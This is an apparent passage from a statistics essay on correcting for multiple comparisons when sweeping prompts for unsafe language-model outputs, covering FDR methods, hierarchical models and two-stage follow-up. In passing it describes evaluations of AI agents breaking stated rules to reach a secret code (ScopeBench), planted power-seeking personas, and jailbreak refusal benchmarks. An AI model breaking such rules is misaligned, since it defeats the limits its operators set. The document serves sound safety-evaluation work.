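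If every site has the same null distribution, as in the original example, Heyse's method gives the same list as BH. The mid-p-value, which is the average of the observed p-value and the next smaller possible one, still helps in this case. For three flags it is 0.000079, low enough for BH to list sites with three flags if the list has at least 16 sites. Mid-p-values can push the FDR above the target, but in the example the FDR would be about 4.5%.

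Heyse's method also lacks a strict guarantee. Heller and Gur give a counterexample with two tests in which a 5% target produces an FDR of 5.0025%. The excess is trivial there, but the guarantee is the main reason to use this kind of procedure, so it should hold. Döhler, Durand and Roquain (*Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests*, 2017) add a small correction and prove that the corrected versions control the FDR for independent tests.

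Both papers tested their methods on drug-safety reports from the United Kingdom. Of the 686,911 reports, 2,051 mentioned amnesia, and the aim was to find which of 2,446 drugs had an unusually high share of amnesia reports. In the reanalysis by Döhler and colleagues, BH at 5% found 24 drugs, while Heyse's method and the corrected versions each found 27. Heller and Gur had found 23 with BH and 27 with Heyse's method. One of their four extra discoveries was ethanol, which is well known to cause memory loss. Another was bupropion, an antidepressant that researchers had separately linked to memory disorders in French data. Both cases suggest that BH was missing real signals, though they don't prove that the extra discoveries are generally sound.

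The discrete methods would help a sweep most if its sites differed in sample size or in the judge's error rate. The gain is unlikely to be large, judging by the three or four extra drugs.

### Limiting the chance of a bad list

The FDR is the average FDP over many sweeps, but an evaluator usually runs only one. If the evaluator in the example always listed the sites with three or more flags, about 7% of sweeps would have an FDP above 10%. False discovery exceedance is the probability that the FDP exceeds a chosen limit. An evaluator might require no more than a 5% chance of an FDP above 10%.

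Döhler and Roquain (2019), in *Controlling False Discovery Exceedance for Heterogeneous Tests*, describe two standard procedures and improve on both. The older one, by Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano, compares the p-value at rank k with

ζ(a + 1) / (N − k + a + 1),

where ζ is the accepted chance of a bad list and a is the number of false discoveries that the limit allows among k sites. With a 10% limit, a is 1 at rank 15. Unlike BH, the procedure starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first failure.

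In the example, the first three-flag site is at rank 15, where the limit is 0.00001. Its p-value is 15 times that limit, so the procedure stops there and lists only the 14 or so sites with four or more flags, the same as Bonferroni. The second procedure, by Wenge Guo and Romano, replaces the formula with a binomial calculation. This raises the limit at that rank to 0.00004, which is still below the site's p-value. If the evaluator accepted a 50% chance of an FDP above 10%, Guo and Romano's procedure would list all 34 sites, but the guarantee would be much weaker because it limits only the median FDP.

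For most safety teams, the stronger guarantee probably isn't worth missing 18 sites, since false alarms are easy to check. The guarantee makes more sense when someone outside the team will treat the list as a finding and can't check it.

### Replacing p-values with e-values

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against the null hypothesis whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. The ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) from the two-groups model is an e-value if the evaluator bases f₁ on a suspected unsafe rate. With a suspected rate of 4%, the ratio is 1,200 for three flags and 24,000 for four.

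In the e-value version of BH, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced, the evaluator sorts the sites from the largest e-value to the smallest and lists every site down to the last rank k with an e-value of at least N/(kq). This threshold is about 14,000 at rank 14, which four-flag sites easily meet. It is about 5,900 at rank 34, and three-flag sites fall well short of it. The e-value version therefore finds 14 unsafe sites, while BH finds 32.

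In return, the guarantee holds under any dependence between sites, even if the evaluator guesses the unsafe rate wrong. A wrong guess only reduces power. The evaluator can also multiply a site's e-value by the e-value from fresh outputs, and can stop sampling at any point. If a three-flag site got two more flags in another 50 outputs, its e-value would be about 72,000, which is more than enough. Ordinary BH is the better choice for a single fixed sweep like the example, but e-values suit an evaluator who plans to keep sampling.

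### Use on language models

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use BH in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* to find out how a modification has changed a model's behaviour. They sort prompts into clusters and collect answers from the original and modified models. For each cluster, one language model reads 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model reads the hypothesis and answers to held-out prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer matches the original model. If the scores separate the two models better than chance, the hypothesis gets a small p-value. They then use BH at 5% to choose which hypotheses to keep.

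To test the pipeline, they planted 36 personas, such as "interested in acquiring power", each by adding an instruction to one copy of a model. They ran the pipeline four times per persona, using prompts about the other 35. On average 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, and in every run at least one described the planted persona. About 65% of the clusters produced a matching description, but the rate varied widely between personas. It was only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended not to adopt that persona.

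This is good evidence that the pipeline can detect large changes. We can't learn much from it about false discoveries, because a persona instruction probably alters the answers in nearly every cluster, which leaves hardly any true nulls. A model trained to forget Harry Potter provided a more useful check. On 135 clusters of personality and values prompts, no hypotheses passed. On 50 clusters of sentence-completion prompts, about ten hypotheses passed, and most of them described vaguer or less accurate answers.

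BH's advantage over Bonferroni is greatest when many effects are real. When Pope and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of the 135 hypotheses passed BH. The BH limit at rank 108 is 0.04, while Bonferroni's threshold is 0.00037. With 120 judgments per hypothesis, the scores would have to rank a random pair of answers correctly about 68% of the time to meet Bonferroni's threshold. For the weakest hypothesis that passed BH, the figure was 59%. But the pipeline examines typical answers, and Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures, which a sweep is meant to find.

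Bonferroni-style corrections remain a sensible choice for a few planned comparisons. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests more often when one part of the request is translated rather than another. Three of their four main comparisons showed differences of about 5.3 percentage points, but none was statistically significant after correction across six tests with Holm's method, which is slightly more powerful than Bonferroni. Readers would take each result as a separate finding, so even one false result would matter.

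Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, provide a direct comparison of BH and Bonferroni. They studied whether models treat a combination of two identities differently from what each identity alone would predict, testing 738 combinations. To check their methods, they planted effects of known size in synthetic data and ran a standard regression with both corrections. Recall is the share of planted effects found, and precision is the share of listed combinations that were real:

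| Planted effects | Bonferroni recall | Bonferroni precision | BH recall | BH precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern copied from real answers | 77.6% | 0.93 | 89.3% | 0.64 |
| Effect in one questionnaire item | 99.2% | 0.15 | 99.7% | 0.05 |
| Answers rounded to a rating scale | 85.9% | 0.20 | 95.6% | 0.07 |

BH found more of the planted effects in every case, but even at its best precision, 0.64, 36% of its list was false, which shouldn't happen with a working FDR procedure and a 5% target. One cause was unreliable p-values. When no effects were planted, the regression with Bonferroni still flagged something in 36% of the datasets that used questionnaire scales and in all of those that used individual items.

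Another likely cause is that the regression tested each combination on nine scales, while Rahul and colleagues calculated precision by counting combinations. Suppose ten combinations have real effects on all nine scales, which gives 90 true discoveries. A 5% FDR would allow about five false discoveries. These could easily fall in five other combinations, in which case a third of the 15 listed combinations would be false.

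A safety team could make the same mistake by testing every prompt for 20 kinds of harm, running BH on all the results and then reporting a list of prompts. To get a guarantee about prompts, the team should first combine the evidence into one p-value per prompt.

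## Modelling prompts and categories as a hierarchy

Bonferroni and BH apply the same rule to every site and ignore what an evaluator usually knows about how the sites are related. The prompts may fall into categories such as fraud or self-harm, and a problem with one fraud prompt makes problems with the others more likely. A hierarchical (or multilevel) model includes these relationships. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that such a model usually removes the need for a separate correction.

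### Why partial pooling can replace a correction

Gelman and colleagues rarely believe the usual null hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about wrongly rejecting it than about getting an effect's sign or size badly wrong. In their view, multiple comparisons cause trouble because analysts estimate each effect from its own data alone.

Complete pooling gives every site the same flag rate, and no pooling leaves each site at its raw rate, x/n. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves the estimates towards each other, with the noisiest moving furthest. The Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their error bars.

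Suppose each group's estimate has a standard error of σ_y, and the true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of σ_θ. The z-score for a comparison is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error. Partial pooling multiplies it by

1 / √(1 + σ_y²/σ_θ²).

This factor is close to 1 when the groups really differ and close to 0 when most of the observed variation is noise, so the correction is strongest where false findings are most likely.

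Gelman and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points and the typical standard error was 12.5, so the factor was about 0.37. With the uncorrected classical analysis, 7% of the comparisons between schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. The share of simulations with at least one significant comparison fell from 47% to 5%.

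The hierarchical model can also be less cautious than a standard correction. In a comparison of average maths scores across US states, where the real differences are large, it supported more confident claims than an FDR procedure did.

If the prior is right, the posterior probabilities stay calibrated even for sites that the evaluator chose for their high counts, because each probability is already conditioned on all the data.

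If the prior is wrong, this protection can fail. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "puts more of a burden on the model". In particular, the groups at each level must be exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance tells them apart. They give the example of a study with five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups, and warn against treating the 120 combinations as exchangeable. A sweep that crosses harms with languages and jailbreak styles has the same problem. (They point out that classical corrections also treat all comparisons alike.)

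They concede that effects of exactly zero can make sense in genetics, and that FDR methods may suit a field with a few real effects among a vast number of zeros. The worked example is much closer to genetics than to exam coaching, since 99% of its sites have the same flag rate. I therefore expect their argument to apply to a sweep only if the prior allows for that large null group.

### A three-level model

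Let x_ij be the number of flags at prompt i in category j, out of n outputs. A simple three-level model is

x_ij ~ Binomial(n, θ_ij)

logit(θ_ij) ~ Normal(α_j, σ_prompt²)

α_j ~ Normal(α₀, σ_category²).

The first line covers the outputs at a prompt, the second covers the prompts in a category, and the third covers the categories tested on one language model. The logit, log(θ/(1 − θ)), maps rates between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so a normal distribution can describe the transformed rates. A flag rate of 0.2% has a logit of −6.2, and 4% has a logit of −3.2. The evaluator also needs priors for the overall level α₀ and the two spreads.

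The first line assumes that outputs at the same prompt are independent. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated evaluations often vary more than a binomial distribution predicts, especially for AI agents. If flags cluster, three at one site are weaker evidence than three independent flags would be.

A Beta distribution can replace the normal one in the second line. If category j has a mean flag rate of m_j, and the prior is worth s outputs, the earlier shrinkage formula becomes

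(x + s·m_j) / (n + s).

The strength s increases as the spread between prompts decreases. With n = 50, the site's own data get 83% of the weight if s is 10, but only 5% if s is 1,000. The Gamma prior fitted to the earlier worked example had a strength of about 166, which gives the site's own data 23% of the weight. With that strength, a site with three flags has an estimated rate of 1.5% in a category that averages 0.2%, and 2.2% in one that averages 1%.

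The model also shrinks each category's estimated mean towards the overall mean. In the example, a category with 500 prompts would have around 60 flags, enough to estimate its mean fairly well. A category with ten prompts would have about one flag, so its estimated mean would move most of the way towards the overall mean, unless the categories differ greatly.

### Uncertainty about the prior

Plug-in empirical Bayes estimates the prior and then treats it as known, which can go wrong, as in the coaching study. The raw estimates for the eight schools ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. The maximum likelihood estimate of the spread between schools is zero, which, taken literally, would give every school an effect of 7.7 points with a standard error of 4.1. The full Bayesian analysis averages over all plausible spreads and gives estimates from 5 to 11 points, with standard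 deviations of 6 to 8.

A sweep of thousands of prompts would usually give a good estimate of the spread between prompts. But with only eight or ten categories, the spread between categories is about as uncertain as the spread between those schools, so the full analysis is worth the extra computing.

The software usually fits such a model by simulation, producing thousands of draws. Each draw is a complete set of values for the overall level, the spreads and every site's flag rate, and sets appear in proportion to how well they fit the data and the priors. Because the spreads differ from draw to draw, the estimated flag rates reflect uncertainty about the prior.

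### From the model to a list

A continuous prior gives zero probability to any exact flag rate, such as 0.2%, so the evaluator has to choose a tolerance ν and ask whether a site's flag rate θ exceeds it. Because θ includes the judge's mistakes, ν should be above the judge's error rate, or even perfectly safe sites will exceed it.

A site's probability of being null is then the share of draws in which θ is at or below ν. The evaluator ranks the sites by this probability and applies the averaging rule from the two-groups model, which keeps the list's average null probability at or below the target. The evaluator can also calculate the share of listed sites with rates at or below ν in each draw. The spread of these shares across draws shows how much the list's FDP could vary.

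The shape of the prior matters a great deal here. The table gives the null probabilities for the worked example under the true prior and under the fitted Gamma prior, which is almost the same as a Beta prior at such low rates:

| Flags at the site | True prior, any ν from 0.2% to just under 4% | Gamma prior, ν = 0.5% | Gamma prior, ν = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 89% | 97% |
| 1 | 97% | 50% | 80% |
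| 2 | 62% | 20% | 53% |
| 3 | 8% | 6% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1% | 12% |

With a target of 10% and a tolerance of 1%, the Gamma prior lists only the roughly 14 sites with four or more flags, no more than Bonferroni does. With a tolerance of 0.5%, it lists the 34 sites with three or more flags. The choice of tolerance matters only because the smooth prior puts many sites at rates between 0.2% and 4%, where the example has none.

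It can also be far too lenient. With a tolerance of 0.5% and a target of 15%, the list grows to all 106 sites with two or more flags. The model's estimate of the expected share of false discoveries is 14%, but the true share is 44%. An evaluator who compared the fitted prior's predictions with the observed counts, as described earlier, would notice the poor fit before using the list.

A prior with a spike at the null rate gives that exact rate a positive probability, so it needs no tolerance around it. The posterior probability of the spike is the lfdr. The amount of shrinkage also varies with a site's flag count. The Gamma prior moves every site's estimate 77% of the way to the overall mean, while the true two-groups prior moves the estimates for one-flag sites most of the way and those for three-flag sites much less.

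The drawback is that the spike treats only one exact rate as null. If the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of outputs at a harmless site, a model with a spike at 0.2% will classify that site as unsafe, given enough outputs. A tolerance of 1% would avoid this problem. An evaluator can combine the two ideas by replacing the spike with a narrow range of rates.

A hierarchy can also include a null group, with the share of unsafe sites varying by category. If 5% of a category's sites are unsafe instead of 1%, the probability that a site with two flags is null falls from 62% to 24%. For a sweep like the example, this model seems a better starting point than the smooth three-level model.

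### Use on language models

Hierarchical models are still rare in AI evaluation, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. The paper compared four ways of measuring uncertainty. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results.

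*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that uses only frequentist methods, though it calls a Bayesian version an exciting direction for future work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a package for hierarchical analysis. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe models whose levels are language models, domains and subdomains. They write that no adjustment for multiple comparisons is needed because a single model estimates all the parameters at once. That reason is incomplete, because a single model with a separate flat prior for each site would return estimates close to the raw rates. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) states that the parameters must also come from a common distribution.

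Some of their priors also assume more similarity between categories than a sweep might have. One example uses a prior under which the odds of success in different domains should differ by only about 10%. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh that prior when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A few dozen flags in a category would do much less to outweigh such a prior.

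Luettgau and colleagues' third example is closest to a sweep. They ran four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, typically with ten attempts per task. On most tasks the models either always passed or always failed. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task, drawn from a shared Beta distribution, fitted better than one without separate rates. They report only averages and the effects of reasoning effort, but the same structure could yield an exceedance probability for each task. A sweep would need a different prior, because a Beta distribution can peak at both 0 and 1 but not at both 0.2% and 4%.

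*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to decide when an evaluation has enough data. Testing stops when the 97% credible interval for a group's average score is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten attempts each, this rule would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

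The rule works much better for estimating averages than for finding rare failures. With the default settings, a group that scores below 1% needs an interval narrower than one percentage point. The average flag rate in the worked example is 0.24%, so a sweep could meet that standard without showing which sites were unsafe. The group model estimates a rate for each item, but it doesn't allow rates below 0.25%, which rules out the 0.2% rate of the example's null sites. In simulations, its nominal 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time, so a posterior probability from such a model isn't a guaranteed error rate.

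Evaluators who doubt the prior can also use many priors. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets the evaluator give ranges for the prior's settings and reports upper and lower bounds on the results. In the worked example, a prior worth 50 outputs gives a two-flag site an estimated rate of 2.1%, while one worth 500 gives 0.6%. If both priors are plausible, the data aren't enough to tell whether the site's rate is above 1%.

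Their model's lowest level is the subdomain, such as basic Python problems. It pools information across subdomains within a domain but treats domains such as coding and law as independent, then weights the results by expected use to estimate the language model's overall reliability. They tested it with two subdomains per domain, too few to show how similar subdomains are, so the prior largely determined the amount of pooling. The method could flag single sites if an evaluator put individual prompts at the lowest level, but they didn't try this.

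A trial of AI assistance in biology shows how far pooling can move an individual result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks, with or without access to language models. Among all participants, success did not differ significantly between the two groups on any single task. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model that pooled the tasks, and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

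Three of the tasks formed the trial's core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it, compared with five of the 76 without, a ratio of 0.79. The pooled model estimated the ratio at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate was above 1 because the model also used the other results, and the group with language models had done better on four of the five tasks.

Hong and colleagues also tried other models, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. A safety team that needs a list of unsafe prompts depends on individual estimates, so it should check whether a reasonable change of prior would change the list.

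## Confirming every flagged site instead of correcting for many tests

Pooled estimates, p-values and hierarchical models all work with the flags that a sweep has already produced, but a safety team can easily collect more data. Drawing another 500 outputs from a prompt may take minutes, whereas a geneticist who wants to check a surprising gene has to recruit new patients. It might therefore be simpler to recheck every flagged site than to correct for the number of tests.

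### The case against correction

Suppose a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent in one of 50 outputs at one site, and an expert confirms that they would work. That proves the model can produce them, whatever happened at the other 9,999 sites. Corrections for multiple testing allow for flags that arise by chance, and the expert has already ruled that out for this flag. The worked example has about 1,190 flags, which one person could read in a work week at two minutes each.

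Checking every flagged site also makes sense if a miss is at least 33 times as bad as a false alarm, because the lfdr cut-off based on their relative harm then includes every flagged site.

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to adjust for multiple comparisons. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Kenneth Rothman, the founding editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, argued that adjustments that prevent false findings also hide real ones, so scientists who are too afraid of wrong leads will miss important discoveries. He also objected to the "universal null hypothesis" behind adjustment, which treats chance as the default explanation for whatever researchers observe, because he thought science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Savitz and Olshan agreed with him in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic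 Data* (1995), complaining that critics often doubt a finding because of its context rather than the methods that produced it.

Rothman's point about leads fits a safety sweep well, but his point about chance doesn't, because 99% of the sites in the example are null and judge error produces most of the flags. Andrew Frane points out that the Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate even when some effects are real, so it doesn't depend on the universal null hypothesis.

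Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, call Rothman's position extreme, but they see a logical problem with frequentist corrections because nothing in the theory determines which tests to count. Their example is a Swedish study of whether changes in grandparents' food supply affected grandchildren's deaths from heart disease. One of its eight main comparisons was significant, with a p-value of 0.04. A critic corrected that result for 24 tests, including 16 from a secondary analysis. By that logic, researchers could make any main result nonsignificant by running enough unrelated secondary tests. Sjölander and Vansteelandt prefer a Bayesian prior that links the hypotheses, so that other results matter only as far as they are relevant.

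Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, reply that going without a formal adjustment may be defensible for one focused question but is "wildly impractical in large-scale searches". They don't recommend Bonferroni instead. They think it makes sense only when real effects are very rare and false alarms are so much worse than misses that finding a few percent of the real effects would be acceptable. In a safety sweep, real effects are very rare, but false alarms aren't that much worse than misses.

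Whether following up every flag is practical depends largely on how often the judge flags safe outputs. In the example, 1,029 sites have at least one flag. If the judge flagged 2% of safe outputs instead of 0.2%, more than 6,000 null sites would have at least one, and drawing 500 new outputs at each would require over 3 million in total. The evaluator would then need to rank the flagged sites, for example by lfdr.

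### A two-stage sweep

With the judge in the example, the evaluator can recheck everything:

1. Draw 50 outputs at each of the 10,000 sites.
2. Keep every site with at least one flag, which is about 942 null sites and 86 unsafe ones.
3. Draw 500 fresh outputs at each of these sites.
4. List the sites with eight or more new flags.

A null site now averages one new flag and an unsafe site averages 20, so their flag counts barely overlap. The list contains about 86 of the 100 unsafe sites and, on average, 0.01 null sites.

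This procedure still includes a correction. With the conventional p-value threshold of 0.05, a site would need only four new flags to make the list, and about 18 null sites would make it. The cut-off of eight happens to be the Bonferroni cut-off for 1,029 tests. For 10,000 tests it would be nine, which would change almost nothing, so the evaluator doesn't need to decide which tests to count. A strict cut-off missed many unsafe sites in the original sweep, where they averaged only two flags, but it misses almost none now that they average 20.

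The second stage roughly doubles the number of outputs, so the fair comparison is with a single-stage sweep of about 101 outputs per site:

| Design | Total outputs | Unsafe sites listed | Null sites listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage of 101, at least four flags | 1.01 million | 57 | 0.6 |
| One stage of 101, at least three flags | 1.01 million | 77 | 12 |
| 50, then 500, at least eight new flags | 1.01 million | 86 | 0.01 |
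| 50, then 200, at least four new flags | 0.71 million | 83 | 0.7 |

The single-stage sweep does worse because it uses 99% of its outputs on null sites. In the two-stage design, about 8% of the sites that reach the second stage are unsafe, and each site there gets ten times as many outputs as before. The last row suggests that 500 outputs is more than this example needs, though the extra outputs would help with sites whose flag rate is closer to the judge's error rate.

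Geneticists adopted this design when testing a full set of genetic markers was expensive. Thomas, Casey and colleagues (2009), in *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies*, put the typical saving at about 50%. In one optimised design with 500,000 markers, researchers would test 30% of their subjects on every marker and the rest on only the roughly 1,850 most promising markers. This would cost 40% as much as a single-stage study with the same power.

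Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010), in *Distilled Sensing*, explain why the gain can be so large. Their procedure measures every case crudely, drops those with negative readings, and repeats. With normally distributed noise, each round removes about half of the null cases and very few of the real effects, so the remaining cases get more precise measurements on a similar budget. They prove that a single round can locate the real effects reliably only if their strength grows in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of cases. With repeated rounds, the strength can grow arbitrarily slowly. The proof doesn't apply directly to flag counts, because a first round of 50 outputs loses 14% of the unsafe sites in the example.

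The size of the second stage also affects power. In simulated searches for active drug compounds, *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control* (2017) found that a two-stage design with an optimised number of repeat measurements had more power than a two-stage BH design, with the FDR held at 5%.

### Why flagged sites look worse than they are

The 1,029 flagged sites averaged 1.16 flags in their first 50 outputs, an apparent flag rate of 2.3%. Their true flag rate averages about 0.5%, because most of them are null sites that happened to get a flag. The evaluator selected these sites because they had flags, so their first 50 outputs give rates that are too high on average.

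Geneticists call this the winner's curse. *The projack* describes a study that tested 480,000 genetic markers for links to psoriasis. When the researchers measured ten of the top markers again in a larger sample, all ten had weaker effects. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found the same bias in language-model leaderboards. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that first-place scores are between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. To check their correction for this bias, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The first-place score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

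Fresh outputs avoid the problem because they weren't used to choose the sites. If the evaluator adds the first counts back in, the bias returns. Suppose the second stage is only 50 outputs, and the evaluator lists every followed-up site with at least three flags in the combined 100. About ten of the 942 null sites would be false discoveries, because each starts the second stage with at least one flag. An evaluator who ignored this might expect only one, since the probability that a null site gets at least three flags in 100 outputs is 0.00115. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) warns that an analyst can't in general "forget" about the screening stage unless the second-stage evidence is independent of it.

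The first counts can still help if the cut-off allows for how the evaluator chose the sites:

| Rule after 50 more outputs at each flagged site | Unsafe sites listed | Null sites listed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two new flags | 51 | 4.4 |
| At least three flags in all 100 outputs | 72 | 10 |
| At least four flags in all 100 outputs | 55 | 0.5 |

The rule in the last row finds more unsafe sites than the one that uses only new flags, and it lists fewer null sites. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) reports that in two-stage genome studies, combining the stages almost always gives more power, even though it requires a stricter threshold.

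Combining the stages also changes how the evaluator should divide the budget. With about a million outputs, the evaluator could draw 80 at every site and about 137 more at each flagged site, then list those with at least five flags across both stages. The list would include about 91 unsafe sites, five more than with the 50-then-500 design, and an expected 0.8 null sites. The gain comes from the larger first stage, which leaves only four unsafe sites without a flag.

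The simplest way to estimate how often a listed site fails is to use only the fresh outputs. In *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, Bowden and Dudbridge (2009) derive a more precise estimator for genome studies that also uses the first-stage data, after adjusting for selection.

### Deciding where to sample next

A fixed second stage samples the same number of outputs from every flagged site, although a few dozen may be enough for some. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead choose which prompt to sample next after each output. They want to know how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a threshold ν, where a pass might be a refusal or a correct answer.

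Each prompt starts with a Beta(a, b) prior for its pass rate. After r passes in n outputs, the posterior is

Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

From this they calculate gₘ, the probability that prompt m has a pass rate above ν. The number of prompts above the threshold has a mean equal to the sum of the gₘ and a variance equal to the sum of gₘ(1 − gₘ). A prompt adds most to the variance when gₘ is near one half and almost nothing when it is near 0 or 1. The algorithm draws its next output from the prompt expected to reduce the variance most. A greedy version bases this choice on each prompt's average pass rate under the posterior, while Thompson sampling uses a random draw from the posterior, which adds some exploration. The greedy version was slightly more efficient.

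The simulations compared both versions with equal sampling, using stored outputs and 1,000 runs on each of four benchmarks. The greedy version needed 43–44% fewer outputs than equal sampling on GAIA and ALFWorld, the two benchmarks for AI agents. On MT-Bench, which compared two models' answers to 80 prompts, it needed less than half as many.

Repeated sampling also changed the estimates of how reliable the systems were. In a single run on GAIA, the agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly, but the most likely number of questions it would answer correctly more than 90% of the time was only six.

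Adaptive sampling had little advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The threshold was a refusal rate of 95%, and the model exceeded it on nearly every request. Confirming such a high rate takes many outputs for every request, so there was little reason to favour one request over another. With a threshold of 80% or lower, a few refusals were enough to settle most requests, and the greedy version saved 54–84%.

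These savings reflect how quickly the estimate approaches the one that all the stored outputs would give. Kher and colleagues also compared the estimates with a count of prompts whose raw pass rate was above the threshold. Measured against that count, the error from equal sampling after an average of ten outputs per prompt was only 2% larger than the greedy version's on ALFWorld and 11% larger on GAIA. It was at least three times as large when measured against the estimate from all the stored outputs. They attribute the difference to noise in the raw rates, which came from only 20 outputs per prompt.

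A sweep for rare failures resembles the JailbreakBench case, because nearly all its sites are alike and their flag rates are close to any useful threshold. The prior would also cause trouble, because Kher and colleagues give each prompt its own Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and share no information between prompts. Under this prior, a site in the worked example with no flags in 50 outputs would have a 31% chance of a flag rate above 1%. This implies that about 2,800 of the sites without flags have rates above 1%, when only 13 or 14 do. The algorithm would therefore spend much of its budget on clean sites. A prior estimated from the whole sweep would fix this, and Kher and colleagues suggest hierarchical modelling as future work.

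### Sites that follow-up misses or misjudges

Follow-up at flagged sites can't find the unsafe sites that had no flags. A small first stage can miss many of these, as Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. For each of 5,694 prompts, they drew five outputs, then 150 more in a separate run. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts had no flags in the first run, and 790 of these had at least one in the second. With Gemma 3n E4B, 5,610 prompts had no flags in the first run, and 214 of these had at least one in the second. For both models, the prompts flagged only in the second run were more than half of all prompts flagged in that run.

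Finding the unsafe sites that had no flags takes many more outputs per site. In the example, the 50-then-500 design uses about 12,000 outputs for each unsafe site it finds. Repeating it at the 8,971 sites with no flags would find about 12 more unsafe sites, using roughly 75,000 outputs for each.

Broadwater and Broadwater reduce the number of outputs needed to find missed failures by predicting which unflagged prompts are most likely to fail. They trained a classifier on the text of the prompts and the results of the first run. The 10% of unflagged prompts that it ranked highest included 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Ranking prompts by their similarity to flagged ones worked almost as well, finding 24% and 17%. If the classifier did as well in the example, the number of outputs needed for each extra unsafe site would fall to between 30,000 and 40,000, still about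 three times the original number.

Resampling also can't remove a judge error that recurs at the same site, because the false flags recur just as real failures do. Of the 771 Qwen prompts with a flag in the first run, 764 had one again in the second. But when one of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, about 19% of those the judge had called failures turned out to be acceptable.

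In the worked example, a harmless prompt that the judge misreads in 4% of outputs would get about 20 flags in the second stage and easily pass the cut-off of eight. Sampling more outputs would only make the mistake look more certain, so a person or a different judge has to read the flagged outputs. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar problem in genetics, where systematic measurement errors make the most significant findings more likely to be false.

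## Judge errors and what counts as a false discovery

A perfect judge would make most of the statistics unnecessary. In the worked example, no null site would be flagged, all 86 or so flagged sites would be unsafe, and one unsafe output would prove that the model can fail at that site. False discoveries arise because the judge flags some safe outputs, or because the evaluator tolerates a low rate of real failures and a site within the tolerance happens to get many flags.

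Some tests come close to having a perfect judge. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent could reach a secret code only by breaking a stated rule. Any agent that submitted the code had broken the rule, so a simple script could prove 227 violations in 1,440 runs, and these need no statistical test. Agents can also break the rule without submitting the code. A language-model judge reported 331 such cases, but an expert reviewed 50 of them and found that only 36 were real, so interpreting the 331 requires an estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

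### From unsafe outputs to flags

Suppose a share u of the outputs at a site is unsafe. The judge's recall r is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of safe outputs that it flags. Unsafe outputs contribute ru to the site's flag rate, and safe ones contribute f(1 − u):

θ = f(1 − u) + ru.

Solving for the true unsafe rate gives

u = (θ − f) / (r − f).

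This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the worked example, a flag rate of 4% means that 4.8% of outputs are unsafe if the judge's recall is 80%, and 7.6% if it is 50%.

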